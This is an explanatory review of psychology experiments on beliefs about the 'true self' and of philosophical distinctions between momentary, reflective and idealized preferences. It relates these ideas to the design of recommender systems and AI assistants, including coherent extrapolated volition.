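# Folk beliefs about the true self and public attitudes toward serving idealized preferences

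## What is the difference between a true self, a momentary preference and an idealized preference?

People often explain a person's inner conflict by saying that one of the competing wishes is what the person really wants. Psychologists study this habit using the idea of a true self, the part of a person that people regard as who he or she really is. Researchers who work on recommendation systems and AI assistants ask the related question of whether these systems should serve what a user wants at the moment or what the user would want on reflection. Some AI theorists go further and propose that a very powerful AI should act on the wishes people would have if they knew more and reasoned better.

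"Real", "authentic" and "ideal" mean different things in different fields, so a finding about whether readers think the real Scrooge is the miser or the reformed man can end up, a few steps later, as evidence about how to build an AI. Judging that inference mostly requires keeping the concepts separate.

### The true self as a folk concept

A folk concept is an idea that ordinary people use to make sense of the world, whether or not it is useful to science. *The True Self* (Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, 2017) treats the true self as a folk concept and distinguishes it from the self as a whole, which includes everything about a person, such as their body, mind, intentions, whims and dispositions. One tradition in social psychology draws the boundary of the self at the skin, so that a person's own motives are inside it and the pressure of circumstances is outside. People also distinguish between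 characteristics within the self, and see only some of them, the true self, as making a person who he or she is. Strohminger and colleagues call the rest superficial or peripheral. This surface self includes traits that people see as imposed from outside, such as a manner someone adopts to please a crowd.

In the musical *Grease*, Sandy trades her wholesome manner for leather and swagger. The swagger is hers, but she is performing for her peers, and audiences do not see it as the real Sandy. Scrooge the miser and Scrooge the humanitarian are both Scrooge, yet readers conclude that the second has found his true nature. An addict may want the drug and also want to stay sober, and people tend to think one of these desires is more authentic than the other.

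One reason to think people distinguish the true self from the self in general is that they judge the two differently. People judge themselves more favorably than they judge others when asked about the self in general, but they think as well of a stranger's true self as of their own. The distinction also bears on how meaningful people find their lives. Strohminger and colleagues imagine a woman who wants both to make a lot of money and to create a beautiful work of art. She may count both desires as hers, but if she places only the second in her true self, satisfying it will add to her sense of meaning in life in a way that the money will not.

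Experiments on the true self commonly use a vignette, a short story about a person who changes or is torn between two desires. Participants judge how far the change or the desire belongs to the person's true self. They tend to attribute whatever is morally good to the true self, a tendency called the good true self effect. These experiments measure what people believe, so even if every reader of *A Christmas Carol* agreed that the generous Scrooge is the real one, that would only be evidence about readers' beliefs.

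Some psychologists, including Carl Rogers and Abraham Maslow, have claimed that true selves actually exist. Strohminger and colleagues disagree, because what an observer assigns to someone's true self depends on the observer's own values and persists despite any amount of contrary evidence. People will call a man good deep down even when everything he has ever done suggests otherwise. Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one. Their argument is a reason not to use the folk concept in science, but it leaves open whether people have some stable set of commitments that a better-defined concept could capture. Showing that would require evidence about the commitments themselves, which surveys of observers' beliefs cannot provide.

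### One man, four kinds of preference

Preferences raise a different set of distinctions, as one example shows. A man lies in bed at midnight, scrolling through short videos. He says he would rather be reading the novel on his nightstand. If he thought for a month about how he spends his evenings, he might want something else.

| Kind of preference | In his case | How anyone could find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
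| Momentary | The next video | Watch what he does, or ask what he wants now |
| Ideal | The novel | Ask what he would ideally want |
| Reflective | Whatever he endorses after the month | Wait a month, then ask |
| Idealized | Whatever he would want with better information and better reasoning | Work it out; he may never hold this preference |

The momentary preference is the one a video app can record. Economists call a preference inferred from people's choices a revealed preference. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) reports that efforts at alignment, or making AI systems act in accord with human goals or values, rely heavily on signals of this kind, although a person may click on something without benefiting from it or valuing it. Behaviour is also ambiguous because many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour optimal, as Iason Gabriel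 points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). The man's swiping is equally consistent with a love of the videos, insomnia or dread of the morning.

Researchers learn people's ideal preferences by asking for them. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, participants answered two questions on a 100-point scale, "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" An "actual" preference in this sense is a momentary preference, though here the participants stated it themselves. Neither question requires any reflection, so an "ideal" answer may express a settled view of how someone wants to live or only a sense that an article is respectable to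 read.

A reflective preference does require the thinking. Over the month, the man might confirm that he wants to read, decide to keep the videos because they are the one part of the day when nobody needs anything from him, or decide he wants to be asleep by eleven. Any of these could turn out to be his reflective preference, so his midnight remark about the novel is weak evidence of where he would end up.

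Whether a person endorses something on reflection can also depend on when they are asked. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person, looking back from a later state of preference, still supports the course that events took. The answer therefore depends on how much time has passed, so the man could endorse his evenings after a month and reject them after a year. Later answers are not necessarily better. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks whether an AI should follow a person's latest answers, earlier ones or some combination when their moral preferences shift over time. According to the paper, this depends on why the answers changed. If the later answers express preferences that have become well formed, they deserve weight. If the person's preferences are still forming, it may be better to keep presenting cases and wait.

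Idealized preferences are even further from anything observable. They are what a person would want if better informed, more thoughtful or otherwise improved, even if that improvement never happens. Gabriel's 2020 paper lists informed preferences among the possible goals for an AI, meaning what I would want the system to do "if I were rational and informed". To serve them, a designer has to correct the preferences people show, and the data don't determine which corrections to make. The designer of an app that aimed at the man's informed preferences would have to decide which facts and which errors of reasoning matter to how he spends his nights.

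Better information does not guarantee a good result either. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* cites David Hume's view that someone can be fully informed, reason soundly about how to achieve their goals, and still have any goal, including harming themselves or others. The man could know everything about sleep deprivation and still want the videos. The paper therefore distinguishes informed preferences from well-being, which is what is objectively best for a person. Sleep might be good for him even if no amount of information would make him want it.

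The word "ideal" is especially confusing here because it has two meanings. Khambatta and colleagues use "ideal preference" to mean an answer to a survey question. In the philosophy of well-being, as Gabriel and colleagues describe it, "ideal" preferences are those a person would have if fully informed and given time to deliberate rationally, which are the idealized preferences in the table. A survey in which people ask for their ideal preferences therefore does not show that they want an AI to act on what a better-informed version of themselves would conclude.

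### Wanting not to want

The man scrolling at midnight may want to watch the next video and also wish he did not want to. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called the desire to watch a first-order desire, because it is a desire to do something or not to do it. The wish to be rid of that desire is a second-order desire. Frankfurt thought that the capacity to form second-order desires, and so to want to be different from what one is, distinguishes persons from other animals.

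Frankfurt's own main example is an addict who takes a drug unwillingly. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt writes that this addict may say he is moved to take the drug by "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts him with the "wanton", who may have the same conflicting first-order desires but has no preference about which wins. For example, two people could scroll through the same videos until two in the morning while half wanting to read, and differ only in that one wants the desire to read to win. On Frankfurt's account, a person has free will when the desire that moves him to act is the one he wants to be moved by, so the unwilling scroller lacks it.

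A second-order desire is easy to confuse with an ideal preference. For example, a man can say he would ideally read instead of scrolling because he expects to enjoy the book more, without having any view about his desires. Khambatta and colleagues describe an ideal preference as one that people desire to hold, which resembles Frankfurt's second-order desire, but participants could have answered their question with either a desire about their desires or a preference about what to do.

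The folk notion of a true self also differs from Frankfurt's account, which is based on a person's own attitudes toward his desires. People judging someone else's true self may rely on their own values instead. For example, they can decide that a contented miser is generous deep down, even though he has never wished to be.

### Idealized values as a target for AI

Designers who want an AI to serve idealized values specify a way of working out what people would want under better conditions, and the AI acts on the result. This is a form of indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for finding good values instead of a fixed list. The most frequently discussed example comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box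 B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to humanity. Yudkowsky describes it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. Extrapolating a volition means predicting how someone's wishes would change under these conditions. If Fred knew more, he would choose box B. With more time to think, a person who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would prefer a simpler one. The condition that we be closer to the people we wish we were covers conflicts like Frankfurt's. In one example, Fred decides to murder Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but his motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, he would look back on the plan in horror, so Yudkowsky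 leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, contrasts pizza toppings, on which even extrapolated people might differ and which the AI should leave alone, with being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would oppose. In Yudkowsky's outline, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%.

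Extrapolations also differ in what Yudkowsky calls distance. Over a short distance, the person would readily accept the conclusion on hearing it. For example, the man in bed would put the phone down if he remembered his six o'clock train. Over a medium distance, the person would need extended education and argument to accept it, and over a long distance, their present self would not understand it. Yudkowsky thinks a person helping someone else should stay within the short distance, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of meddling in the name of helping, but he does not hold an AI to the same limit.

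Yudkowsky describes the scheme as an "initial dynamic", a first process for asking what humanity wants, which might lead to its own replacement. If people continued to live under it, he would have it set a few background rules and leave the details of individual lives, such as bedtimes, alone. Arbital reserves it for an extremely advanced AI that its builders already know how to align, and advises against trying it with the first such AI. Researchers have mostly asked the public about news feeds and assistants, which are very different from this scheme.

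### From a true desire to a right design

Research on the true self leaves two gaps in the case for building AI that serves idealized preferences. One is that people can call a desire someone's true desire without wanting it served. The man may agree that his real self is the one who wants to read and still resent a phone that hides the videos. His wife may agree too, and think that the evening is his to waste. Saying which desire is truly his appears to describe him, but wanting a system to act on that desire means giving the system permission, which people may refuse because they distrust the company behind the app or like making their own mistakes.

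The other gap is between what people want served and what it is right to serve. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* bases this on the distinction between facts and values, arguing that what people do or believe does not settle what ought to happen, because they could be mistaken. For instance, a majority might welcome a paternalistic assistant that blocks other people's choices for those people's own good, but its popularity would not make the paternalism permissible. Public attitudes may still matter. Gabriel and colleagues argue that the principles governing AI should come out of fair social deliberation and have people's active endorsement, so what people want can help make a design legitimate. A questionnaire is at best a small part of such deliberation, since respondents can answer it without hearing from anyone who disagrees.

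## Do people see morally good changes as revealing the true self?

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), a paper with three studies, became the model for experiments on the good true self effect. Study 1 had only 130 participants and used very short stories, but later teams have reused its stories and questions, so their studies share any quirks in its design.

### The original design

Each vignette asked participants to imagine a man who "is different from you in almost every way", including his occupation and tastes, and whose behaviour had changed. In one story, Omar used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect. Other participants read the reverse, in which Omar used to treat ethnic minorities with respect and now mistreats them. Both versions contain the same two kinds of behaviour, so any difference in how people judge them must come from the direction of the change.

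Eight of the stories had a moral subject. Besides Omar's, they dealt with alcoholism, terrorism, business practices, a police officer, a boss, a father and a boyfriend. Every participant read four of the eight in a version where the person improved and four in a version where the person got worse. Everyone also read four neutral stories, about people whose preferences shifted between Macs and PCs, cats and dogs, city and country, or football and baseball. The neutral stories provide a baseline for how readily people attribute any change to the true self. Without it, a gap between improvements and deteriorations could mean that people are especially likely to attribute good changes to the true self, especially unlikely to attribute bad ones to it, or both.

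After each story, participants answered two questions. The wording below comes from *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures* (De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, 2018), which reused the whole design. In a forced choice, participants picked what aspect of Omar's personality caused him to treat minorities with respect: his true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), his surface self ("the things that he learned from society or others") or neither. Each participant's score for improvements was the number of true-self answers, from 0 to 4, and deteriorations and neutral changes were scored the same way. Participants also rated from 1 to 9 how far Omar, now that he behaves this way, is being true to the deepest aspects of his being.

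The forced choice and the rating overlap less than they seem to. The forced choice concerns what caused a change, while the rating concerns how well the man's present behavior fits him. Switching from a Mac to a PC hardly expresses a man's true self, but it doesn't conflict with it either, so he could score low on the forced choice and near the middle on the rating.

Newman and colleagues found that improvements scored higher than deteriorations on both measures. Partial eta squared, the share of variance a factor explains once other factors are set aside, was .39 for the forced choice and .33 for the rating. These effects are very large for social psychology, but with 130 participants the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the forced choice runs from .25 to .51.

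### A replication with 803 participants

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study as a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the hypotheses and analysis plan before the researchers collect any data. This makes it hard to adjust the plan afterwards to suit the results. Chambers (2025), in the editor's published recommendation *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, confirms that none of the data existed when the plan was approved.

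Lee and Feldman recruited 803 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept the original stories but removed names and genders, so that Omar became "someone" and the father became a parent. The original researchers had assumed, without testing it, that readers would find the improvements good and the deteriorations bad. Lee and Feldman asked participants to rate each change from −100 (very bad) to 100 (very good). The assumption held for every story, with average ratings from 67 to 84 for the improvements and from −51 to −84 for the deteriorations.

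The study also added two scales from 0 to 100, one for how much a change reflected the person's true self and one for how much it reflected the surface self. Unlike the forced choice, which made participants pick one, the scales let them rate both high or both low.

| Measure | Good change | Bad change | Neutral change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced choice: true-self answers out of 4 | 2.72 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
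| Being true to oneself, 1–9 | 6.81 | 5.23 | 5.74 |
| Change reflects true self, 0–100 | 68.4 | 54.9 | 45.7 |
| Change reflects surface self, 0–100 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

In Lee and Feldman's replication, participants attributed good changes to the true self much more than bad ones on every measure. Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was larger for good versus bad changes than in the original study, at 0.62 compared with 0.53 for the forced choice and 1.24 compared with 0.56 for the rating. Partial eta squared was smaller than in the original, at .20 compared with .39 for the forced choice and .22 compared with .33 for the rating. But it also includes the neutral stories, so the drop doesn't show that the gap between good and bad changes shrank. The effect looks secure, though its size depends a good deal on how it is measured.

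The results for neutral changes fit less well with the idea that people see the true self as good. If people thought that only goodness lies deep down, they should attribute a slide into cruelty to the true self less than a switch from preferring cats to preferring dogs. In the forced choice and on the 0–100 scale, participants instead attributed bad changes to the true self more than neutral ones. They traced bad changes to the true self slightly more than half of the time, and neutral changes not much more than a third of the time. Bad changes scored below neutral ones only on the 1–9 rating.

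These results may differ because of how the questions were worded. People may think that moral conduct, good or bad, comes from somewhere deeper than a taste in computers. That would lead them to rate both good and bad changes above neutral ones when asked about causes. They may also think that someone who has turned cruel is at odds with himself in a way that a new PC owner is not, which would lower their ratings of bad changes when asked about being true to oneself. No one has tested this explanation directly, but it fits all three measures.

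Good and bad changes scored practically the same on the surface-self scale (47.4 and 47.6), and neutral changes looked the most superficial. So although people attribute improvements to the true self more than deteriorations, they do not dismiss deteriorations as superficial. The summary "people think the true self is good" could mislead readers, because the average participant in this study was closer to undecided than to excusing the bigot as a decent man led astray.

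### Differences between the stories

The averages also hide large differences between the stories. The shares below are worked out from Lee and Feldman's counts for the forced choice.

| Story | Chose true self for the improvement | Chose true self for the deterioration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorism | 77% | 46% |
| Alcoholism | 65% | 35% |
| Police officer | 79% | 50% |
| Business practices | 78% | 51% |
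| Ethnic minorities | 66% | 56% |
| Parent | 72% | 63% |
| Romantic partner | 63% | 68% |
| Boss | 44% | 59% |

Four stories show gaps of 26 points or more, and two show gaps of around ten. The small difference for the romantic partner could be due to chance, as it could in the original study. The boss story shows the reverse pattern. When the boss improved, more participants attributed the change to his surface self (224) than to his true self (180), and when he got worse, most attributed it to his true self. Lee and Feldman write that every improvement drew more true-self than surface-self answers, but their table shows otherwise for the boss. On the 1–9 rating, the boss story weakly followed the usual pattern.

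A boss might be an exception because a manager who starts behaving better may have been warned by superiors or given training, and the forced choice defines the surface self as what someone "learned from society or others". Lee and Feldman worry that this definition imposes the researchers' idea of the surface self on participants, who may think society helped to form the true self. They suggest defining the surface self instead as the shallower and more peripheral parts of a person, or not defining it. They also found a weak positive correlation between perceived social norms and true-self ratings on the 1–9 scale, which is hard to reconcile with a true self that consists of whatever society did not teach.

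The alcoholism story raises a different doubt, because participants found it the least morally charged of the eight in both directions, yet it produced one of the widest gaps in the forced choice and the widest of all on the 1–9 rating. Moral approval alone would not predict that. Many people probably think of a craving for drink as something that takes hold of a person from outside, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. If so, some of what looks like a belief in people's moral goodness is a belief about addiction. Eight stories are too few to establish what makes the gap large or small, but they do show that readers draw on ideas about the particular behaviour as well as a general faith in people.

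Some participants complained that the stories didn't explain why a person had changed, so they could not say whether the change reflected who he was. Motives would surely matter outside the laboratory. For example, someone who stops cheating customers because the police are watching has given little evidence that he is good at heart.

Each participant got one of two fixed sets of stories, and the gap between good and bad changes in the forced choice was 0.84 points out of 4 in one set and only 0.31 in the other. In a review published with Chambers's recommendation, Sergio Barbosa was surprised by the difference and suspected that the fixed sets were the cause. Lee and Feldman thought full randomization would have been better but kept the fixed sets to stay close to the original study. As a result, nobody can tell how much of a story's result comes from the story itself and how much from the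 others in its set.

### Asking the question outright

The stories measure only indirectly whether people think the true self is good, so Lee and Feldman also asked directly. At the end of the survey, participants rated from 0 to 100 how morally good and how morally bad their own true self was, and then did the same for the average person's. They gave their own true self 82.8 for good and 15.0 for bad, and the average person's 71.8 for good and 27.2 for bad.

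The belief that the true self is good is much clearer here than in the stories. People with a higher opinion of the average true self also tended to give improvements higher true-self ratings, but the correlation was modest (.28). Someone can believe that true selves are generally good and still judge a particular case on other grounds.

The eleven-point gap between one's own true self and the average person's conflicts with Strohminger and colleagues' claim that people think as well of a stranger's true self as of their own. The conflict may arise because "the average person" is a category, not an individual like Omar. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people attribute good essences to individual members of other groups while thinking badly of the group's essence. Having people rate their own true self and one named stranger's on the same scale would help settle the matter.

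### Which changes make someone a different person?

In a related group of experiments, researchers leave out the phrase "true self" and ask whether someone who has changed is still the same person. Philosophers since John Locke have often thought that memory makes someone the same person over time. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), who compared moral beliefs with memories and preferences, explain that this view is appealing because memories form a continuous record of someone's consciousness and no two people share the same ones.

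Ordinary people give morality more weight. Strohminger and Nichols (2014) used imaginary cases, such as a brain transplant that alters one part of a patient's mind. Participants judged that a change in moral traits altered who the person was far more than almost any other change, including changes to memory, perception, basic thinking, personality and desires. The paper also cites earlier research in which people were reluctant to take drugs to enhance traits they considered fundamental to themselves, especially empathy and kindness. Wong and Feldman repeated Strohminger and Nichols's work in 2025, and FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the result as successful in its entry *The essential moral self*.

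These experiments show that people treat morality as central to a person. To test the stronger claim that people treat goodness as central, Kevin Tobia varied whether a person changed for better or worse. The case of Phineas Gage inspired him. Gage was a nineteenth-century railroad worker who survived an iron rod through the head, and his character reportedly changed for the worse. In Tobia's 2016 experiments, a fictional person went from kind to cruel or from cruel to kind. Participants thought that becoming cruel changed who the person was more than becoming kind did, although the two changes were equally large.

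One explanation is that people assume everyone is good underneath. They would then see a cruel man who becomes kind as moving toward his true self, and a kind man who becomes cruel as moving away from it. The effect also appears in everyday cases. In *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, Earp, Skorburg and colleagues (2019) told 235 Americans about Jim, a guitar-playing 27-year-old who had either become addicted to drugs or recovered from an addiction. On a scale from 0 (the same person) to 100 (a completely different one), participants rated Jim 74 on average when he became addicted and 65 when he recovered.

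Addiction changes more than morals, so this comparison alone could reflect a belief that the drug acts on Jim from outside and recovery returns him to normal. Earp and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments. In one, they told participants how the drug affected Jim's moral character, and he still seemed more changed after moral decline than after moral improvement. In another, they used four new stories and also asked whether each character had moved closer to his true self or farther from it. The answers supported the true-self explanation. The six experiments had 3,620 participants in total and are the best evidence that the asymmetry concerns morality and does not come only from beliefs about drugs.

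### Is he a different person, or just different?

In 2018 the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected that these studies measure similarity, not identity. Bloom had co-authored the original true self experiments. "The same person" can mean someone who resembles his earlier self, or one and the same individual. If a gentle man comes home from a war vicious, his sister may well say that he is a different person now, but she will not think that someone else has replaced her brother, and she will still expect him to pay back the money he borrowed before he left. On Starmans and Bloom's view, participants who call a character "a different person" are using the phrase as the sister does, and the experiments show only that moral changes make people very unlike their former selves.

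De Freitas and colleagues replied that moral goodness does belong to people's idea of personal identity. The asymmetry is their strongest point. If participants were judging only how different the later man was from the earlier one, it should not matter whether he went from cruel to kind or from kind to cruel, since the difference is the same. Similarity might still explain the result, though, because judgments of similarity can also depend on the direction of comparison. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky found that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

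Research on objects gives the reply some independent support. De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues asked how people decide whether an object is the same individual over time, and found that their answers depend partly on whether they think a given trait is good or bad. The researchers' explanation is that people credit the object with an underlying essence. Asking whether something is the same individual is closer to asking about identity than asking how much someone has changed.

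The objection is still strong for the studies of people. Earp and colleagues averaged four items into a single score. One asked how much Jim had changed as a person, which is plainly about similarity, and another asked whether participants agreed that "there is a sense in which" he was not the same person anymore. Answers to all four rose and fell together, so participants did not seem to distinguish similarity from identity. The scale also lets someone be 65% of the way to being another person, but being the same individual does not normally come in degrees. Even the recovered Jim scored above the midpoint, yet hardly anyone would conclude that he no longer owed the debts he ran up as an addict.

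None of this affects the forced-choice result in Newman and colleagues' study, because participants chose which part of Omar was responsible for what he now does, not whether he was the same person. Even if Starmans and Bloom are entirely right about identity, people would still trace good changes to the true self more often than bad ones.

### Misanthropes

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether only people who think well of others believe in a good true self. They gave 280 Americans a short misanthropy questionnaire, with statements such as "You cannot be too careful in your dealing with people". Each participant also read six of Newman and colleagues' stories, in which the characters either all changed for the better or all changed for the worse. Some participants then rated how far the character was being true to himself, and others rated how likely he was to go back to his old ways.

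The more misanthropic participants were, the more they expected a reformed character to relapse, though they were no less inclined than others to expect a fallen one to recover. Their pessimism about relapse did not extend to their judgments of the true self. In the most misanthropic group, 39 people, improved characters averaged 5.92 on the 1–9 scale and worsened ones averaged 4.10. Apparently someone can expect Omar to go back to abusing his neighbours and still think he is more himself when he is not abusing them.

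A companion experiment asked about weakness of will and avoided the words "true self", in case the phrase itself suggests something noble. People readily call an assassin weak-willed if he resolves to quit and then kills for the money, but are less inclined to say so if he resolves to kill and his conscience stops him. Earlier research had traced this difference to beliefs about the true self. Misanthropes showed the same difference. Neither experiment detected an effect of misanthropy, but the samples were fairly small, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. It is much less likely that misanthropes have the opposite pattern of judgments.

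### Other countries

The early experiments drew on Americans, who tend to describe themselves by their private, inner qualities. In many other societies, people more often describe themselves through their relationships and roles, a pattern psychologists call interdependence. Lawrence Hirschfeld and two other commentators raised this point in an online discussion of the research. In *'True self' Journal Club*, Strohminger said the question of whether the findings hold across cultures had "touched a nerve".

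De Freitas and colleagues ran the complete Study 1 design in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. Participants completed twenty sentences beginning "I am", and their answers confirmed that the samples differed as expected, with American answers the least interdependent and Russian answers the most. The good true self effect still appeared in all four countries, with a partial eta squared in the forced choice of .38 in the United States and between .27 and .29 elsewhere. The gap between good and bad changes did not differ detectably between countries.

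Countries differed in how often participants appealed to the true self. Out of four improvements, Americans credited an average of 2.51 to the true self, Russians 2.15, Singaporeans 1.77 and Colombians 1.68. Participants in Colombia and Singapore credited good changes to the true self more often than bad ones, which is all that the effect requires, but they usually did not say that the true self had caused a good change.

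The samples also limit the conclusion. The Americans came from Mechanical Turk and averaged 36 years of age, while participants in the other three countries were recruited at universities and averaged between 21 and 25. Differences between the Americans and the others could therefore reflect age or education as well as culture. The researchers dropped 68 of the 170 Singaporeans and 62 of the 266 Colombians after an attention check. De Freitas and colleagues call for studies in small-scale societies, such as those of hunter-gatherers and herders, where the idea of an inner self might differ more.

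De Freitas and colleagues suspect that the effect is stable because it reflects how people think about many things, not only the self. People tend to believe that many things have a hidden essence, which psychologists call essentialism, and they tend to believe that the essence is good. In an earlier experiment, participants read about a nation with good laws in some regions and bad laws in others, and concluded that the good laws reflected what the nation truly was. Similar results hold for universities, bands and scientific papers. If this explanation is right, people who call someone good deep down may be applying this general way of thinking more than they are assessing human nature. It is still unclear why people assume that essences are good. De Freitas and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may think of everything as having a purpose and of its essence as fulfilling that purpose.

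### Children

If the belief comes from a general habit of thought, we might expect it to appear early in life. In research that Strohminger and Nichols cite, children judged goodness to be more stable than intelligence and other features of personality. Previous studies of moral identity had tested only adults, so Heiphetz and colleagues (2018) studied it in children.

According to the researchers' summary in Science Trends, *Do moral beliefs shape personalities in adults and adolescents*, pre-adolescents, like adults, thought that changing a widely shared moral belief would alter a person more than changing a controversial one would. The large changes in how people think about identity during adolescence therefore do not seem to explain why people see shared moral beliefs as central to identity. De Freitas and colleagues cite other work by Heiphetz and her co-authors for the possible explanation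 that people consider moral traits especially important for getting along with others.

Someone can think that shared moral beliefs are central to who a person is without thinking that people are good deep down. A child, for example, might say that a boy who stops believing that hitting is wrong has changed a great deal, and that a boy who starts believing it has changed just as much. The researchers found the familiar asymmetry in adults, who saw more change when a good moral belief turned bad than when a bad one turned good. A 2020 study by Lefebvre and Krettenauer, which used a design close to Newman and colleagues' Study 1, provides more direct evidence about age. Lee and Feldman report that people across the age groups tended to see the true self as moral and thought that moral changes reflected it more strongly than changes in social convention or personal taste.

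## Whose values decide what counts as someone's true self?

Almost everyone who reads about Omar thinks he improves when he starts treating ethnic minorities with respect. Because readers agree, his story cannot show whose idea of goodness they are applying. To find out, researchers need stories about changes that some readers welcome and others regret, as is the case with many changes in political views.

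### Liberals and conservatives

In their second study, Newman and colleagues gave 201 people eight such stories. Four described changes conservatives tend to favor: from homosexuality to heterosexuality, from being unpatriotic to patriotic, from atheism to religion, and from promiscuity to monogamy. The other four described changes liberals tend to favor: from denying global warming to supporting the environment, from sexism to egalitarianism, from greed to generosity, and from vandalizing abortion clinics to leaving them alone. Participants rated how far they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling them to the new way of life, "and then this true self emerged".

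Liberals and conservatives differed slightly in which changes they attributed to the true self. The interaction between participants' politics and the kind of change had a partial eta squared of .04, with a confidence interval of .00 to .11. Lee and Feldman could not fully reproduce some of the follow-up statistics from the published figures, though they considered the discrepancies minor.

Lee and Feldman repeated the study with 803 participants, and the pattern was clear. The ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral.

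| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The interaction had a partial eta squared of .35 in the replication, against .04 in the original. One possible reason is that the original study made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative", while the replication let people in the middle call themselves independents and left them out of the main comparison. But a second analysis placed all 803 participants on a seven-point scale from extremely conservative to extremely liberal and produced almost the same figure, .34. The original estimate may have been imprecise. Lee and Feldman also replaced a slider with a nine-point scale, and they collected their data in 2022, when Americans may have been more politically divided. The two studies alone are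 not enough to tell which of these explanations are right.

Suppose a woman called Ruth has gone from atheism to religion and from denying global warming to supporting the environment, and two of her neighbors, a liberal and a conservative, each rate these changes at their group's average. The liberal rates her environmentalism 6.11 and her faith 4.89, a difference of 1.22 points. The conservative rates her faith 6.63 and her environmentalism 5.57, a difference of 1.06 points. Although both neighbors know the same facts about Ruth, the liberal is readier to believe that her environmentalism was always part of her true self, and the conservative is readier to believe this of her faith.

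The neighbors rank Ruth's two changes in opposite orders, but neither flatly rejects what the other believes. The liberal, whose rating of 4.89 is close to neutral, is undecided about whether her faith comes from her true self, and the conservative mildly agrees that her environmentalism does.

Most of the disagreement also concerns the conservative changes. Extremely conservative participants gave those changes an average rating of 7.03, compared with 4.34 among extremely liberal participants. For the liberal changes, the averages were closer, at 5.54 and 6.22. The two sets of stories were not closely matched, which probably explains the difference. Few conservatives would object to a greedy person becoming generous or a vandal giving up vandalism, but many liberals would see no improvement in a gay man becoming straight. Participants did classify all eight changes as the researchers intended,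 though they saw the move to monogamy as only slightly conservative (−22 on a scale from −100 to 100) and the move to generosity as only moderately liberal (34).

A better set of stories would show each change in both directions, as Omar's story does, so that some participants read about an atheist finding religion and others about a believer losing it. The comparison between liberals and conservatives is still informative, because both groups read the same eight stories. Participants rated how liberal or conservative each change was, but not how good it was, so the link between politics and moral approval is an inference.

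### The observer's values or society's?

Observers might also rely on what they think society approves of. Changes that fit social norms should seem more authentic if people think of the true self as the part of a person that gets along with others, but less authentic if they think being true to oneself means resisting what others expect. Lee and Feldman therefore asked participants to rate how well each change fit social norms.

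Changes that seemed more normal also seemed slightly more authentic. The correlation was .21 for the liberal changes and .16 for the conservative ones, so perceived norms accounted for less than 5% of the variation in true-self ratings. In the stories about people like Omar, perceived norms had almost no correlation with the forced choice. Lee and Feldman suggest that belief in a moral true self may serve to encourage socially acceptable behavior, but correlations this weak do little to support that. They also don't establish cause. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, so someone who approves of a change may rate it as both normal and authentic because of that approval.

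### Happiness, weakness and blame

Psychologists had found, in separate lines of research, that people apply descriptions such as "happy" and "weak-willed" differently depending on whether they approve of what the person does, even though these descriptions seem morally neutral. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) proposed that four of these asymmetries come from a belief that everyone is good deep down. People who hold this belief would think that someone who behaves badly is acting against his or her true self, and this would affect how they describe that person in other respects.

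The experiment on happiness shows how the explanation is supposed to work. Psychologists generally define happiness as frequent positive emotion, little negative emotion and satisfaction with one's life. Each of 161 participants read about a character who had all three. In one version, Maria looks after three children who love her and still makes time for her old friends. In another, she chases celebrities around Los Angeles and no longer bothers to be honest or nice to her old friends unless they know someone famous. Both Marias feel good almost every day. The other pairs of stories were more extreme, including one about a nurse who either helps or poisons patients.

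Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the character was happy. They then rated whether she was living the life she should be living, and whether, deep down, she felt very differently about her life from how she felt on the surface.

| Statement | Good life | Bad life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She is happy | 6.25 | 5.21 |
| She is living the life she should be living | 5.78 | 1.59 |
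| Deep down, she feels differently about her life | 3.93 | 5.35 |

Newman and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether one measured variable could account for the link between two others. Participants' answers fit a chain in which they disapprove of the character's life, infer that she is dissatisfied deep down, and so judge her less happy. The chain no longer fit when the researchers reversed the order of the two middle steps.

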